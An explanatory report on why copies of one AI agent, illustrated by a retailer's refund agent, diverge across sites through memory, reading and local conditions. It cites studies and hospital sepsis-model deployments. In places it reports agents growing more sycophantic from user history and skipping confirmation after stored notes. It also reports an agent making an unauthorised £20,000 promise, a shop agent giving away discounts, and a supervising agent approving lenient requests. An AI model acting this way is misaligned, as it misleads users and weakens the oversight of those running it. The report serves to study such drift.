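If every branch mostly handles harmless work, this effect would be common drift: all the copies would become more willing to act. The copies could diverge if some branches receive many more harmful requests than others. Zhao and colleagues added 50 harmful tasks to the agents' experience and controlled which responses entered memory. When GPT-4o stored its refusals, it became less likely to carry out harmful requests, but it also completed fewer harmless ones. When it stored only cases where it had carried out a harmful task,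 it became less safe than after harmless work alone.

At the refund desk, a copy at a branch with many fraudulent claims might similarly store refusals and become too strict with honest customers, while a copy at a branch with little fraud might become too willing to pay. This is an extrapolation, because the researchers chose by hand what the agents remembered.

The order of events seems to matter less for safety than the events themselves. Al-Tawaha and colleagues shuffled thousands of office messages before building an agent's memory from them, then tested the agent with a fixed set of requests. In most of the memory systems, violations still increased as memory grew. Order did matter for one system, which arranges its notes in a tree and did much better after a full shuffle. Violation rates reached 30% to 50% in some systems, but an office should expect far lower rates, because the researchers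 chose many of the test requests for having caused violations in a pilot.

The same study shows how an agent can use a summary of some people's cases to decide another person's. A memory system combined two employees' severance payments, £15,000 and £25,000, into a general range for European staff. When a third employee asked what to expect, the agent promised £20,000. A copy that handles refunds could make a similar promise to the next customer after summarising a few large goodwill payments.

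### What a copy reads

A copy may also read local material that no user wrote for it, such as complaint files or suppliers' manuals. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, tested whether reading changes a model's answers to other questions. They use "belief" to mean observable behavior, either the answer a model gives or the action it chooses.

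Six models answered 51 survey questions on political issues such as gun control, read up to 80,000 words of conservative or progressive writing, and then answered the questions again. The share of answers that changed ranged from 6.7% for GPT-OSS-120B to 27.2% for Grok-4. Grok-4 read the texts only as input, and its weights stayed the same, although AIhub's *The malleable mind* (2026), a summary by Geng, describes it as having been "trained" on them. A copy with frozen weights could therefore change in the same way.

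Models generally moved towards the views they had read. The direction of the changes is better evidence of the texts' influence than their number, because some individual answers may have changed by chance. GPT-5 changed 13.5% of its answers, but many of the changes cancelled out. The share of its answers that were conservative, initially 21.6%, rose by 7.2 points after conservative texts and fell by 1.4 points after progressive ones. Two copies with opposite reading lists would therefore differ by about 8.6 points in that share.

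The cause of a change can be hard to find in the text. In a smaller test with three conservative works, Grok-4 changed 90% of its answers. Geng and colleagues then blanked out up to 200 of the sentences most closely related to each question, and Grok-4 still changed 83% to 90% of its answers. A text's overall slant seems to matter more than any passage about the specific issue, so searching a branch's files for the word "refund" might not reveal why its refund decisions changed.

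Asking a copy for its opinion might also miss the change. After researching political topics online, GPT-5 gave a different answer on 1.7% of questions but chose a different action on 9.9%.

Arguments had larger effects than reading did. After another model spent ten rounds trying to persuade it with facts, GPT-5 changed 72.7% of its answers on moral dilemmas and safety questions. Some customers also argue with the agent when it refuses a request, though rarely for ten rounds. The researchers measured all these changes immediately, so the results don't show whether a short note would carry a change into a later session.

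### Two weeks with real users

Only one of these studies used histories from real users. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, asked 38 students at American colleges to use a chatbot for their ordinary questions for two weeks. The students sent an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then gave several models either each student's conversations or a short memory profile that a model had written from them.

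To test whether the models had become too agreeable, the researchers used ten personal conflicts from a web forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They counted how often a model gave no hint that the poster had done anything wrong. The table shows the statistically significant increases, in percentage points.

| Model | Rate with no history | Rise with a student's conversations | Rise with a student's memory profile |
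|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 12 | 45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | 2 | 33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | 4 | 16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | 25 | Not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

The profiles came with an instruction to personalise the answer, which may explain part of their effect. Unrelated conversations also made three of the models 5 to 15 points more agreeable, so some of the increase does not depend on who the user is.

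These results are mostly evidence of common drift. Jain and colleagues found no significant link between the rise in agreeableness and a student's gender, a student's politics, or how well the model understood the student's personality, although 38 people are too few to rule out a link. If the same happened at the refund desk, customers' histories would make all forty copies more lenient instead of making the Leeds and Bristol copies behave differently from each other.

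In a second test, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini each proposed government policies on ten political topics, and the students rated how well the answers matched their own views. Access to a student's conversation history made no significant difference to the ratings on average. But the more accurately a model had guessed a student's politics from the conversations, the higher the student rated the match. Ratings were about a quarter to half a point higher on a four-point scale when the guess was very accurate than when the model showed no understanding. Users with different views could therefore lead copies of the same model to give different answers, provided their conversations reveal those views.

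### From scripted sessions to branches

The largest effects come from the most artificial histories. Liang and colleagues scripted short first sessions and chose later tasks outside the scope of the notes. Shao and colleagues wrote extreme records in which one kind of action had always succeeded. *MemEvoBench* (2026), a safety test for agents with memory, runs for only three rounds and uses simulated users whose biased feedback favours unsafe habits. These designs can show that a note can change a decision, but not how often ordinary customers would produce such a note.

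Real memories are also much larger than those tested. Liang and colleagues placed the relevant note in the agent's input every time, whereas a branch's software would have to retrieve it from among thousands. They partly tested a fuller memory by adding facts about a user's hobbies. Adding about 1,200 characters changed the rate of unsafe actions by at most five percentage points. With about 2,300 characters, Sonnet 4.6's rate fell from 80% to 53%, mainly because it wrote fewer standing rules, but three other Claude models showed no consistent improvement. Even the longer profile is only a few hundred words, far shorter than four months of refund notes.

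The notes in these experiments also described a single user, while a branch's copy serves many. The copy might apply one customer's request for kindness to everyone, or only to that customer. Liang and colleagues leave the study of agents that share memory across users to future work.

Five of the six models tested belong to one family, and results vary widely even within it. A stored permission made Sonnet 4.6 skip confirmation on most everyday tasks but had little effect on Fable 5. The retailer would need to test the model it uses, and test again whenever it changes models.

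It would also need to choose its test cases carefully, because a serious change may affect few decisions. Suppose 3% of claims exceed £200 and the microwave note makes the Leeds copy bypass the manager on 60% of those. Among 100 typical claims, that adds about two disagreements with Bristol, which would be hard to notice beside the five or so that chance already produces. Among 100 claims above £200, it adds about 60.

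## How much of a copy's behaviour comes from its memory rather than its configuration?

One note about a microwave can change how the Leeds copy handles large claims, but the copy shares its model, instructions and criteria with every other branch. To find out how much memory contributes, researchers have started agents from the same point, let them build up different histories, and compared the results. Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulations in which the agents talk to one another and have no job.

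### Ten agents without personalities

In an early experiment, described in *Spontaneous Emergence of Agent Individuality Through Social Interactions in LLM-Based Communities*, Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2024) placed ten agents on an empty 50-by-50 grid. All ten ran on the same small model, Llama 2 7B, and began with no personality or memories. Only their names and starting positions differed. At each of 100 steps, every agent messaged any others within five squares, rewrote a short summary of its situation that served as its memory, and chose whether to move.

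The researchers gave each agent the 93-question Myers-Briggs questionnaire, which sorts people into 16 personality types, before and after the run. At the start, nine of the ten agents had the same type. By the end, the agents had five types among them, and even those of the same type gave different answers. The agents' memories varied widely, but their messages were mostly about a few topics. For example, one agent wrote about a hidden treasure and its neighbours started searching for it, although the grid was empty.

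A questionnaire written for people predicts an agent's behaviour only roughly. Many scores were also near the middle of their scales, where changing a few answers can change the type. One agent had a different type before the run began, when it differed from the others only in name and position. A further set of simulations, with ten runs for each of several message ranges, gives better evidence that interaction mattered. Agents that could exchange messages developed more types than agents that couldn't.

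However, the before-and-after results come from a single run, so they can't show whether the same agent would become a "commander" again or whether it did so by chance, because of whom it happened to meet. Answering that requires running the same group several times.

### Fifty agents in ten repeated worlds

*Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (Alisch, Murthy and colleagues, 2026) studied fifty agents that all ran on one model, Qwen3.5-122B. Each agent's instructions included a persona, which is a written description of a character, and each agent wrote its own memory. The agents had no tasks, but they could post on a public feed, send private messages or join group chats.

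The researchers ran this world ten times from identical starting conditions, for about 700 hours in total. The worlds could differ only because the software picked words at random, which also changed the timing of the agents' turns. The closest thing to a fleet is the ten versions of a single agent, one in each world, because the fifty agents within a world have different personas.

Testing an agent can change it, because it may remember the questions and mention them to others. To avoid this, the software saved every agent's complete state at eleven scheduled points, including its persona, memory, conversation history and settings. The researchers then rebuilt each agent from the saved files and tested this frozen copy outside the world. The original carried on without a pause and never saw the questions. A retailer could test its branches' agents this way without leaving invented claims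 in their memories.

The researchers compared the worlds on 37 measures, such as how tightly the network of contacts clustered and how often a pair stopped talking. They counted 32 of these as stable. The criterion was lenient:

standard deviation across worlds < 0.71 × average across worlds

A measure that averaged 100 could therefore pass with a standard deviation of 70, but most varied far less. Among the 31 stable measures that the researchers plotted, the median standard deviation was 17% of the average. The five that failed, such as agents' tendency to talk to others from their own region, had averages near zero, so even small variations were large by comparison.

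### The same pairs, sometimes

In every world, the agents talked to many others at first and then settled into a small number of lasting pairs. A pair counted as lasting if its two agents were in contact for at least seven hours in a row. On average, 81 of the 1,225 possible pairs in each world met this threshold.

Some agents are more sociable than others, so some of the same pairs would recur by chance. To allow for this, Alisch and colleagues calculated how many pairs would recur if each agent kept its number of lasting partners in each world but its partners were chosen at random.

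| Worlds in which the pair formed | Pairs observed | Pairs expected from sociability alone |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 544 | 549 |
| At least 2 | 174 | 189 |
| At least 3 | 56 | 53 |
| At least 4 | 23 | 12 |
| At least 5 | 6 | 2 |

About twice as many pairs as expected formed in four or more worlds, so something about those agents draws them together repeatedly. But 370 of the 544 pairs formed in only one world. The counts also imply that any two worlds shared about nine of their 81 lasting pairs, when sociability alone would give between seven and eight. Someone who had watched one world closely could therefore predict much about the shape of the next one, but very little about which agents would talk to each other.

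Early events seem to matter here too. Pairs were more likely to last if the two agents expressed similar emotions in their first two hours of contact and both stood out from the rest of the group. But knowing this barely improved a prediction based on how much the two had talked in those hours, so the emotions may only be a sign of a lively first conversation. Similar scores on personality tests did not predict which pairs would last.

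The recurring pairs may also be specific to this set-up. When the researchers ran ten worlds with a different model, Llama 4 Scout, no pair formed in four or more of them, although sociability alone should have produced about two such pairs.

### Swapping memories and personas

The researchers compared the effects of memory and instructions directly by moving each from one agent to another. They added a 51st agent with a strongly authoritarian persona to a separate world and saved its state as it ran. They then built frozen copies that combined its persona with an ordinary agent's memory, or its memory with an ordinary agent's persona. They did this with twenty ordinary agents.

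Each copy did a set of 40 tasks that produced 105 measurements. The table shows how far each copy's results were from the centre of the ordinary agents' results, on a scale where 1 is the distance of the authoritarian agent's most extreme result.

| Persona | Memory | Average distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 0.19 |
| Authoritarian | Ordinary | 0.57 |
| Ordinary | Authoritarian | 0.60 |
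| Authoritarian | Authoritarian | 0.90 |

Alisch and colleagues summarise both swaps as moving an agent about 60% of the way to the donor. If the gap is measured from the ordinary agents' average of 0.19, the new memory closed 59% of it and the new persona 53%. Memory had the larger effect in 15 of the 20 cases, and the difference is small but statistically significant. The scale measures distance, not direction, but when the researchers plotted the results on their two main dimensions, the mixed copies lay between the ordinary agents and the authoritarian one.

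These percentages add up to more than 100%, so they are not shares of a whole. An authoritarian agent writes an authoritarian memory, so its persona and memory carry some of the same character. The experiment therefore doesn't show that 59% of an agent's behaviour comes from memory. It does show that, with the instructions unchanged, memory can change an agent's behaviour about as much as a rewritten persona can.

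The researchers also made swaps inside a running world, moving the conversation history along with the memory. One ordinary agent took 49 actions in 24 hours without a swap. With the authoritarian agent's memory and history it took none, because the authoritarian agent had already stopped acting. When the authoritarian agent received the ordinary agent's memory and history, it began to act again, but took only four actions.

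Another swap involved two active agents, Leonard and Jacquelynn. Leonard's regular partner, Mary, sent his account 574 messages when nothing was swapped. After the swap she sent it none and started writing to Jacquelynn's account, which now held Leonard's memories, but sent only 30 messages. The relationship had moved with Leonard's memories and conversation history to an account with a different persona.

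The main weakness of these results, when applied to a fleet, is that all twenty frozen-copy comparisons used the same extreme agent as the donor. They also used only one world and one model. The Leeds and Bristol copies have the same instructions, so their memories probably differ much less than those of an ordinary agent and an authoritarian one, and swapping them would change each copy's behaviour less. The agents also had no task to complete, whereas a refund agent has to reach a decision under written criteria, which may reduce its memory's influence on its behaviour.

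### Stable totals and different histories

Whole worlds repeat well even though memory can change an individual agent a lot. This may be because most of the 37 measures combine the behaviour of many agents, so individual differences can cancel out.

If each of the retailer's forty copies behaved like the urn with two balls, the long-run approval rate at any one branch would have a standard deviation of 29 percentage points. The average over all forty would have a standard deviation of only 29/√40, or about 4.6 points. If the retailer could run the same year twice, the fleet's average would be similar both times, but Leeds might have a higher approval rate than Bristol in one run and a lower one in the other.

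In this example, the configuration determines which histories a copy can have and how likely each one is, and the memory records the one it had. Swapping memories between two branches would swap their approval rates and leave the fleet's average unchanged. Head office could therefore see a steady average for months while different branches treated their customers more and more differently.

Smaller experiments show a similar mixture. *Emergent Culture in Minimal LLM Systems* (2026) describes runs of up to 100 cycles in which agents could store whatever they liked. The agents shared several behaviours across runs but organised their memories in three broad ways. In some runs they kept most of their data in a few long entries, while in two others they created 824 and 1,690 entries, with names such as "plant_carnival_mirrors". The runs used several models, so chance may explain only part of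 the variety.

### Conversations that stay in one area

Other evidence suggests that a shared model limits how far agents with separate histories can diverge. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) let three agents on the same model talk for 1,000 rounds with no topic or task. Each agent had a memory of past conversation. The researchers repeated this three times with each of five models.

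To compare meanings, they used a program that turns a passage into a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The distance between two passages is then

distance = 1 − cos(angle between the two lists)

which is 0 when the lists point the same way. The agents kept using new words, but the meaning of what they wrote soon stopped moving. On average, the last 500 rounds were only 0.19 from the first ten. In a separate comparison, human discussions on the website Reddit moved further from their starting points than models' continuations of the same topics, by 0.14 on average. The researchers call this narrowing "semantic collapse".

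Separate runs on the same model also stayed fairly close to each other but did not merge. When the researchers sorted the text into clusters, many runs stayed in one cluster for long periods, and different runs often occupied different clusters. The cluster centres were only 0.16 apart on average.

Differences between the models also persisted through hundreds of rounds of accumulated conversation. The researchers trained a classifier on shorter runs to recognise which of the five models had written a passage. Over the 1,000 rounds, it gave the correct model an average probability of 72% to 99%, depending on the model, compared with 20% for guessing.

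Lowering the temperature from the usual 0.9 to zero did not make the runs identical. In tests on four models, the change had no statistically significant effect on the distance between runs. Kong and colleagues explain that every run gave its agents new names and identifiers, which became part of the conversation and changed how it developed. Rounding on busy servers may have added to the differences.

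At the other extreme, a temperature of 2 made two of the models use many more different words, but their runs became more similar in meaning because much of the text was gibberish.

If the retailer's instructions tell one copy that it works in Leeds and another that it works in Bristol, the different names mean that the two are not quite identical at launch. Similarly, one agent on Takata's grid had a different personality type before it had met anyone. The retailer should therefore include fresh copies with their assigned branch names in the tests it uses to measure the noise floor.

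Collapse in this sense also provides limited reassurance, because it shows only that copies write about similar things. Two reports about a broken toaster would lie close together even if one ended in a refund and the other in a refusal, so a fleet could pass this measure while its decisions diverged.

### When a shared model holds copies together

Detailed instructions seem to make copies behave more alike. In their standard set-up, Kong and colleagues told the agents only that they existed in an infinite space without rules. In another, they told the agents they were AI researchers brainstorming new research directions, and gave each a role, such as critic. This reduced the distance between runs by about 0.2 for three of the four models, even though the instructions told the agents to keep their ideas varied. The fourth model's reduction was smaller and could be due to chance. A refund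 desk has a narrower job than either set-up, so its copies should diverge less.

Memory had the opposite effect in GPT-4-mini, the only model tested without it. Removing its long-term memory cut the average distance between runs from about 0.28 to 0.10, so most of the separation depended on what the agents had stored. However, each condition had only three runs, and changing how the software selected memories reduced the distance by a similar amount. The separation may depend less on having a memory than on which memories the software repeatedly adds to the agent's input.

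Disturbances seem to fade if the software doesn't store them. The researchers inserted unrelated passages into the agents' input every 30 rounds without writing them to memory. Each passage temporarily diverted the conversation, but over 200 rounds the agents did not settle into a new pattern. The Leeds manager's remark about the microwave is different because the copy stores it and can reread it before every large claim.

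Contact between agents can make them more alike, though perhaps only on the surface. On Takata's grid, agents that met wrote similar messages while their memories remained distinct. Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) report a similar pattern in *OpenLife*, where six agents ran for about twelve weeks with access to the internet, messaging and payments. Their messages in a shared chat became more alike, while the work each did on its own became easier to tell apart. The deployment was real but not a controlled experiment, since the agents ran on different models and the developers kept changing the software, often at the agents' request. Even so, an organisation that judged its copies by their messages in a shared channel might overestimate how alike they are.

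The strongest evidence for convergence also comes from closed systems, where the agents received no outside input except occasional interruptions from the researchers. By contrast, each of the retailer's branches has new customers every day, and different ones from the next branch. The retailer's copies share written criteria that help keep their behaviour consistent, but each copy keeps its own notes and never reads the others' messages. No experiment has yet measured which influence is stronger for copies that do a real job under the same rules.

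## What has happened when the same model ran at many sites?

Most published evidence on one model running at many real sites comes from hospitals. The hospital models are much simpler than the refund agent. They estimate a patient's risk from medical records and keep no notes, so unless somebody retrains them, a difference between two hospitals must come from the patients, the staff or the data that reaches the model. The same factors would affect a fleet of agents, in addition to any effects of memory. A few companies have also put language-model agents into several offices, but they have published almost no site-by-site results.

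### One sepsis model, nine hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. In 2018, Epic Systems, a medical records software company, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. Hundreds of US hospitals installed it. The first version combined items from the patient's record using fixed weights, so its configuration was the same everywhere.

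Researchers usually measure the accuracy of such models by AUROC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis a higher score than one who doesn't. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Epic reported 0.76 to 0.83. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and got 0.63 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*). With alerts set at a score of 6, the model flagged 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis.

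That study covered one health system, so it couldn't show how much hospitals differ. In a 2023 research letter, Lyons and colleagues compared nine hospitals in one network, using more than 800,000 patient encounters from January 2020 to June 2022. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* summarises the letter. Patel, Crusco and colleagues later obtained the figures for each hospital from Lyons's team for *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (2026).

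| Hospital | Encounters | Sepsis rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 233,875 | 12.0% | 0.54 |
| B | 97,996 | 12.1% | 0.56 |
| C | 172,929 | 4.0% | 0.72 |
| D | 64,154 | 7.7% | 0.69 |
| E | 74,963 | 8.2% | 0.70 |
| F | 54,206 | 7.2% | 0.69 |
| G | 40,571 | 5.2% | 0.66 |
| H | 33,958 | 6.5% | 0.60 |
| I | 34,065 | 4.8% | 0.72 |

The same model was therefore moderately useful at hospitals C and I and barely better than a coin flip at A. Very little of this difference is due to chance, because the margin of error at each hospital is two points or less.

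The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more patients with cancer. Lyons and colleagues suggest that when patients are sicker, sepsis is harder to tell apart from their other problems. Nine hospitals are too few to separate these factors. Across all nine, the correlation between the sepsis rate and AUROC is −0.80, but without hospitals A and B it is only −0.21.

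### How a fixed model gets different scores

AUROC depends on the patients as well as the model, so it can change when only the patients do. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version of Epic's model on 198,494 encounters at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham, a health system in Massachusetts. The researchers had trained the model once on the health system's own records, left it unchanged throughout the study and hidden its scores from clinicians. For predicting sepsis within the next eight hours, its AUROC was 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on ordinary wards and 0.76 in intensive care. A hospital with a large intensive care unit would probably get a lower overall AUROC than one with a busy emergency department, even if both ran the same model.

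The sepsis rate also affects what share of alerts are correct. Suppose a model catches 60% of sepsis cases and wrongly flags 10% of other patients. At a hospital where 2% of patients have sepsis, 11% of flagged patients will have it. At a hospital where 7% do, 31% will. Staff at the first hospital might conclude that their copy was faulty, even though both copies make errors at the same rates.

A model's score can also change with the definition of a correct answer. Dutta and colleagues scored the same predictions against three standard definitions of sepsis and got AUROCs of 0.94, 0.89 and 0.85. Similarly, identical copies of a refund agent would get different scores if branch managers disagreed about what counts as a wrongly approved claim.

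The same study is also the best evidence that results can be similar across sites. Under the definition used to train the model, its AUROC was 0.88 at the academic hospitals, 0.90 at the community hospitals and 0.89 at two small rural ones. Dutta and colleagues detected no decline over almost six months. However, they grouped the hospitals by type, so the figure for the five community hospitals could hide an unusually poor result at one of them. They also tested the model in the same health system that supplied its training data.

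### Adjusting the model to each hospital

The second version of Epic's sepsis model, released in 2022, lets each organisation fit the model to its own past patients, so the weights are no longer the same everywhere, although the design is. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed it at four US health systems after it went live, over 227,091 encounters. To compare the systems, they found the score at which each system's model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

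| Health system | Encounters | Sepsis rate | AUROC | Score that catches 60% of cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 32,642 | 5.9% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 36,211 | 7.1% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 54,420 | 3.7% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 103,818 | 2.2% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

A single national alert threshold would have had uneven effects. If all four systems had sent an alert at a score of 30, Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, while Emory and MetroHealth would have caught more.

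The old model kept running in the background on the same patients, and its AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. The gap between the best and worst sites was 0.19 with the old model and 0.10 with the new one. Local fitting may have helped narrow the gap, but the new model also had a different design, and none of the four systems ran it without local fitting.

Some of the remaining gap came from how the hospitals work. Epic advises against using the new model's scores in a patient's first hour until a blood count is available. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis cases began in that hour before a blood count was available, compared with 10% at Emory, so laboratory speed affected how many patients the model could help. The study periods also differed, from two months at Emory to almost 18 months in Oregon.

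Even the ranking of the sites depends on the measure. Wong and colleagues found that Emory's AUROC was higher than Oregon's (0.90 against 0.85) when they used one result per patient, but lower (0.76 against 0.79) when they counted every prediction during a patient's stay. An organisation that ranked its sites by one accuracy figure could therefore investigate the wrong site.

Accuracy also differs between hospitals for models that predict conditions other than sepsis. Patel and colleagues reviewed 22 studies of Epic's models and combined the results for five of the models. For each of the five, they attributed at least 93% of the variation in accuracy to real differences between the studies and sites rather than to chance. Even small real differences can produce a percentage that high, because chance variation is tiny when each hospital contributes tens of thousands of patients. The range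 of accuracy is easier to interpret. At seven hospitals in one network, the AUROC of a model that predicts when patients will deteriorate ranged from 0.72 to 0.85.

### Models that age without changing

A model that suits its hospital at launch may suit it less well later. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four clinical AI systems at one healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months. The systems did different jobs, so they were not copies of each other, but nobody changed their weights, inputs or alert thresholds during the study.

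The AUROCs of all four systems fell by two to seven points between the tests before launch and the period after the first six months. Calibration, which is how well the predicted risks match what happens, usually declined sooner. One measure of it is the calibration slope, which is 1 when predicted risks are spread out correctly and lower when they are too extreme. For the system that predicted when hospital patients would deteriorate, the slope fell from 1.01 before launch to 0.88 in the first six months, and later to 0.71. Its AUROC fell only from 0.82 to 0.81 in those first six months, so a hospital that tracked only AUROC would have noticed the problem late.

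The decline was associated much more with missing and delayed inputs, such as vital signs that staff had not yet entered, than with changes in the patients' age or other characteristics. This association doesn't prove the cause, but it suggests that missing data could serve as an early warning, since a hospital can see it immediately but may wait weeks to learn whether a prediction was right. If two hospitals changed their record-keeping in different months, identical models could start to perform differently even if the patients didn't change.

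*Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* (2026) found the same difference between ranking patients and estimating numbers. It tested a model trained on emergency patients from 2016 and 2017, unchanged, on records from the next six years. The model ranked patients slightly better than in training, with an average AUROC of 0.875 against 0.860, but its average daily error in predicting how many beds the hospital would need rose from 0.04 to 7.42.

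Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, looked for ageing in other fields. They took 32 datasets on weather, airline delays, share prices and hospital waiting times, and paired each with four standard kinds of model. For each pair they simulated 20,000 launches on historical data. In each launch, they trained the model on one year of records ending on a random date, then tested it on data from some time later. They measured ageing as

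relative error = (mean squared error at the later date) / (mean squared error at launch)

In 91% of the 128 pairs, the models got worse with age. Some declined gradually, while others worked well for a year and then failed suddenly. On one dataset, a neural network failed suddenly while a simple linear model stayed accurate for years, so changes in the data alone could not explain the failure. These results are more worrying because the study excluded datasets with abrupt changes.

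One of their patterns looks a lot like divergence. In some pairs, the typical error stayed low as the models aged, but the gap between the best and worst quarters of the results widened. These models were of the same kind and age but had started on different dates. The retailer's branches might show something similar if they opened in different months. However, their agents would all have the same weights, whereas each of Vela's models had learned from a different year's data.

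None of these models drifted in the way the Leeds copy of the refund agent could. Their weights are fixed, so each will give the same record the same score years later, and only the records and what they mean have changed.

### Acting on a prediction changes the next model

When an ageing model is retrained on recent data, that data includes the effects of anything staff did in response to its predictions. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (2020) describes this problem at Duke University Hospital, where alerts could lead staff to treat patients who never developed sepsis. In Scotland, family doctors can see a score for each patient's risk of emergency admission. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission in Scotland* warns that doctors may act on the current version's scores, which would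 affect the data used to train its replacement.

Vaid and colleagues tested the effect in a 2023 simulation based on 130,000 critical care admissions in New York and Boston. Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* describes its three scenarios:

- A hospital retrains a model after acting on its predictions.
- It builds a new model after already using another. If alerts about sepsis prevent deaths, for example, a later model that predicts death will learn from altered records.
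- It uses two models at once, and acting on one makes the other's predictions out of date.

In the first scenario, a model that predicted deaths lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after retraining, according to HealthDay (2023). Specificity is the share of survivors the model correctly does not flag, so the retrained model raised more false alarms.

Vaid and colleagues did not compare hospitals that responded differently to the same model, but an invented example shows how such differences could lead two copies to give different estimates. Suppose that 40 of every 100 patients with a certain warning sign die without extra care, and 20 die if they receive it. Two hospitals start with the same model, which correctly estimates the risk at 40% and sends an alert for any risk above 30%. Staff at one hospital act on every alert, so 20 of every 100 such patients die, and the retrained model estimates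 the risk at 20%. Staff at the other ignore the alerts, so 40 die, and the estimate stays at 40% after retraining.

After one round of retraining, only the second hospital still gets alerts for these patients. Staff at the first hospital responded to the sign so well that their model learned it was fairly harmless. If the staff now stop giving extra care, deaths will rise to 40 again and the next retraining will bring the alerts back, much like the oscillating forecasts in the theory of feedback loops.

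This could also happen to agents that learn from outcomes. If the Leeds manager quietly corrects the copy's bad refunds before customers notice, the copy may record them as successes. A copy with a less attentive manager would see the complaints and might learn more from them.

Feedback could also have affected the measurements in the real deployments that Wong, Currey and colleagues followed. An alert may lead a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and their definition of sepsis depended partly on those orders, so a false alarm could sometimes be counted as correct. Sepsis rates did not change noticeably when the new version went live, which suggests that the effect was small. But the hospitals had already been using alerts from the old version, so the earlier rates may have included some of the same effect.

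### Equal test scores, different models

Hospitals that each train their own version of a model face another difficulty, called underspecification, in which a training procedure can produce many models that do equally well on the usual test but behave differently elsewhere. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour et al., 2020) describes the problem. In one experiment, the researchers trained several models to detect eye disease, changing only the random numbers used in training. The models did about equally well on ordinary test images, but their results differed more on images from a type of camera missing from the training data.

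The Scottish developers built their model in a secure computer system and could not take it out because it might have revealed patients' details. Public health staff therefore had to train it again elsewhere, with different software and a different split of the data. The developers checked that the new model matched the old one in AUROC and calibration. This is reassuring, but D'Amour's experiment suggests that the two models could still disagree about unusual patients.

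The retailer's forty copies have the same weights, so they avoid this problem at launch. A similar problem could arise once their memories differ, because a note like the one about the microwave affects only a few large claims and barely changes an overall score.

Regulators have started to allow medical AI to differ from site to site. In guidance finalised in December 2024, the US Food and Drug Administration explained how manufacturers can get planned changes to an AI device authorised in advance. The manufacturer submits a plan that describes the changes, how it will test them, and whether they will be the same on every device or vary with local conditions. Authorisation can therefore cover devices that are identical when sold but differ a year later. However, it applies only to changes that the manufacturer plans, and not to unplanned ones such as the notes an agent writes after a conversation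 with a customer.

### Shops run by agents

Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems in practical jobs, have put agents in charge of small shops in real offices. The agents talk to customers, keep notes and make decisions for months, so they resemble the refund agent much more than a sepsis model does.

The first site was a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, made up of a fridge and some baskets. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (June 2025) describes how an agent based on Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers for about a month. The shop lost money. Its steepest loss began with one customer's joking request for a cube of tungsten, a heavy metal. The request led to a run of orders for what the agent later called "specialty metal items", and the agent bought a batch of metal cubes and priced them below cost. An identical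 agent in another office might never have received that request.

But not every influence lasted. When an employee pointed out that nearly all the customers qualified for the staff discount, the agent announced it would end discount codes but was offering them again within days. With only one shop, nobody can tell whether the agent lost money on metal cubes because of chance events there, or whether any copy would soon have lost money some other way.

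The project then spread to New York and London, and San Francisco got a second machine. Comparing the shops could have directly tested whether they diverged, but Anthropic's second report on the project (December 2025) gives profits only for all locations combined. It doesn't compare the cities or state whether each shop had its own memory.

The configuration also changed repeatedly. Anthropic and Andon Labs replaced the model with Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5, rewrote the instructions, and added tools for tracking customers and stock. They added two agents, one to design merchandise and one to act as chief executive. Weeks with losses became rare, but so much had changed that we can't determine the effect of any one change from the profits. Anthropic's staff, who were the customers, also grew tired of pressing the agent for discounts, so a drop in bad discounts could reflect fewer attempts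 as well as better decisions.

The chief executive's record shows a risk of using one agent to supervise another. It was supposed to stop Claudius from being too generous, and discounts fell by about 80%. But it approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, while refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Anthropic points out that both agents ran on the same underlying model and had many of the same blind spots. If the retailer used another copy of its refund agent to review the branches, that copy might also approve mistakes that the copies have in common.

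Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (August 2025) covers more sites, with seven vending machines in the offices of several AI and technology companies, more than 500 customers and over $14,000 in sales. The agents at these sites also differed. Andon Labs used six models, and some locations had a single agent while at least one had a team of three. The report anonymizes its examples and gives no results by location, so readers can't separate differences between offices from differences between models.

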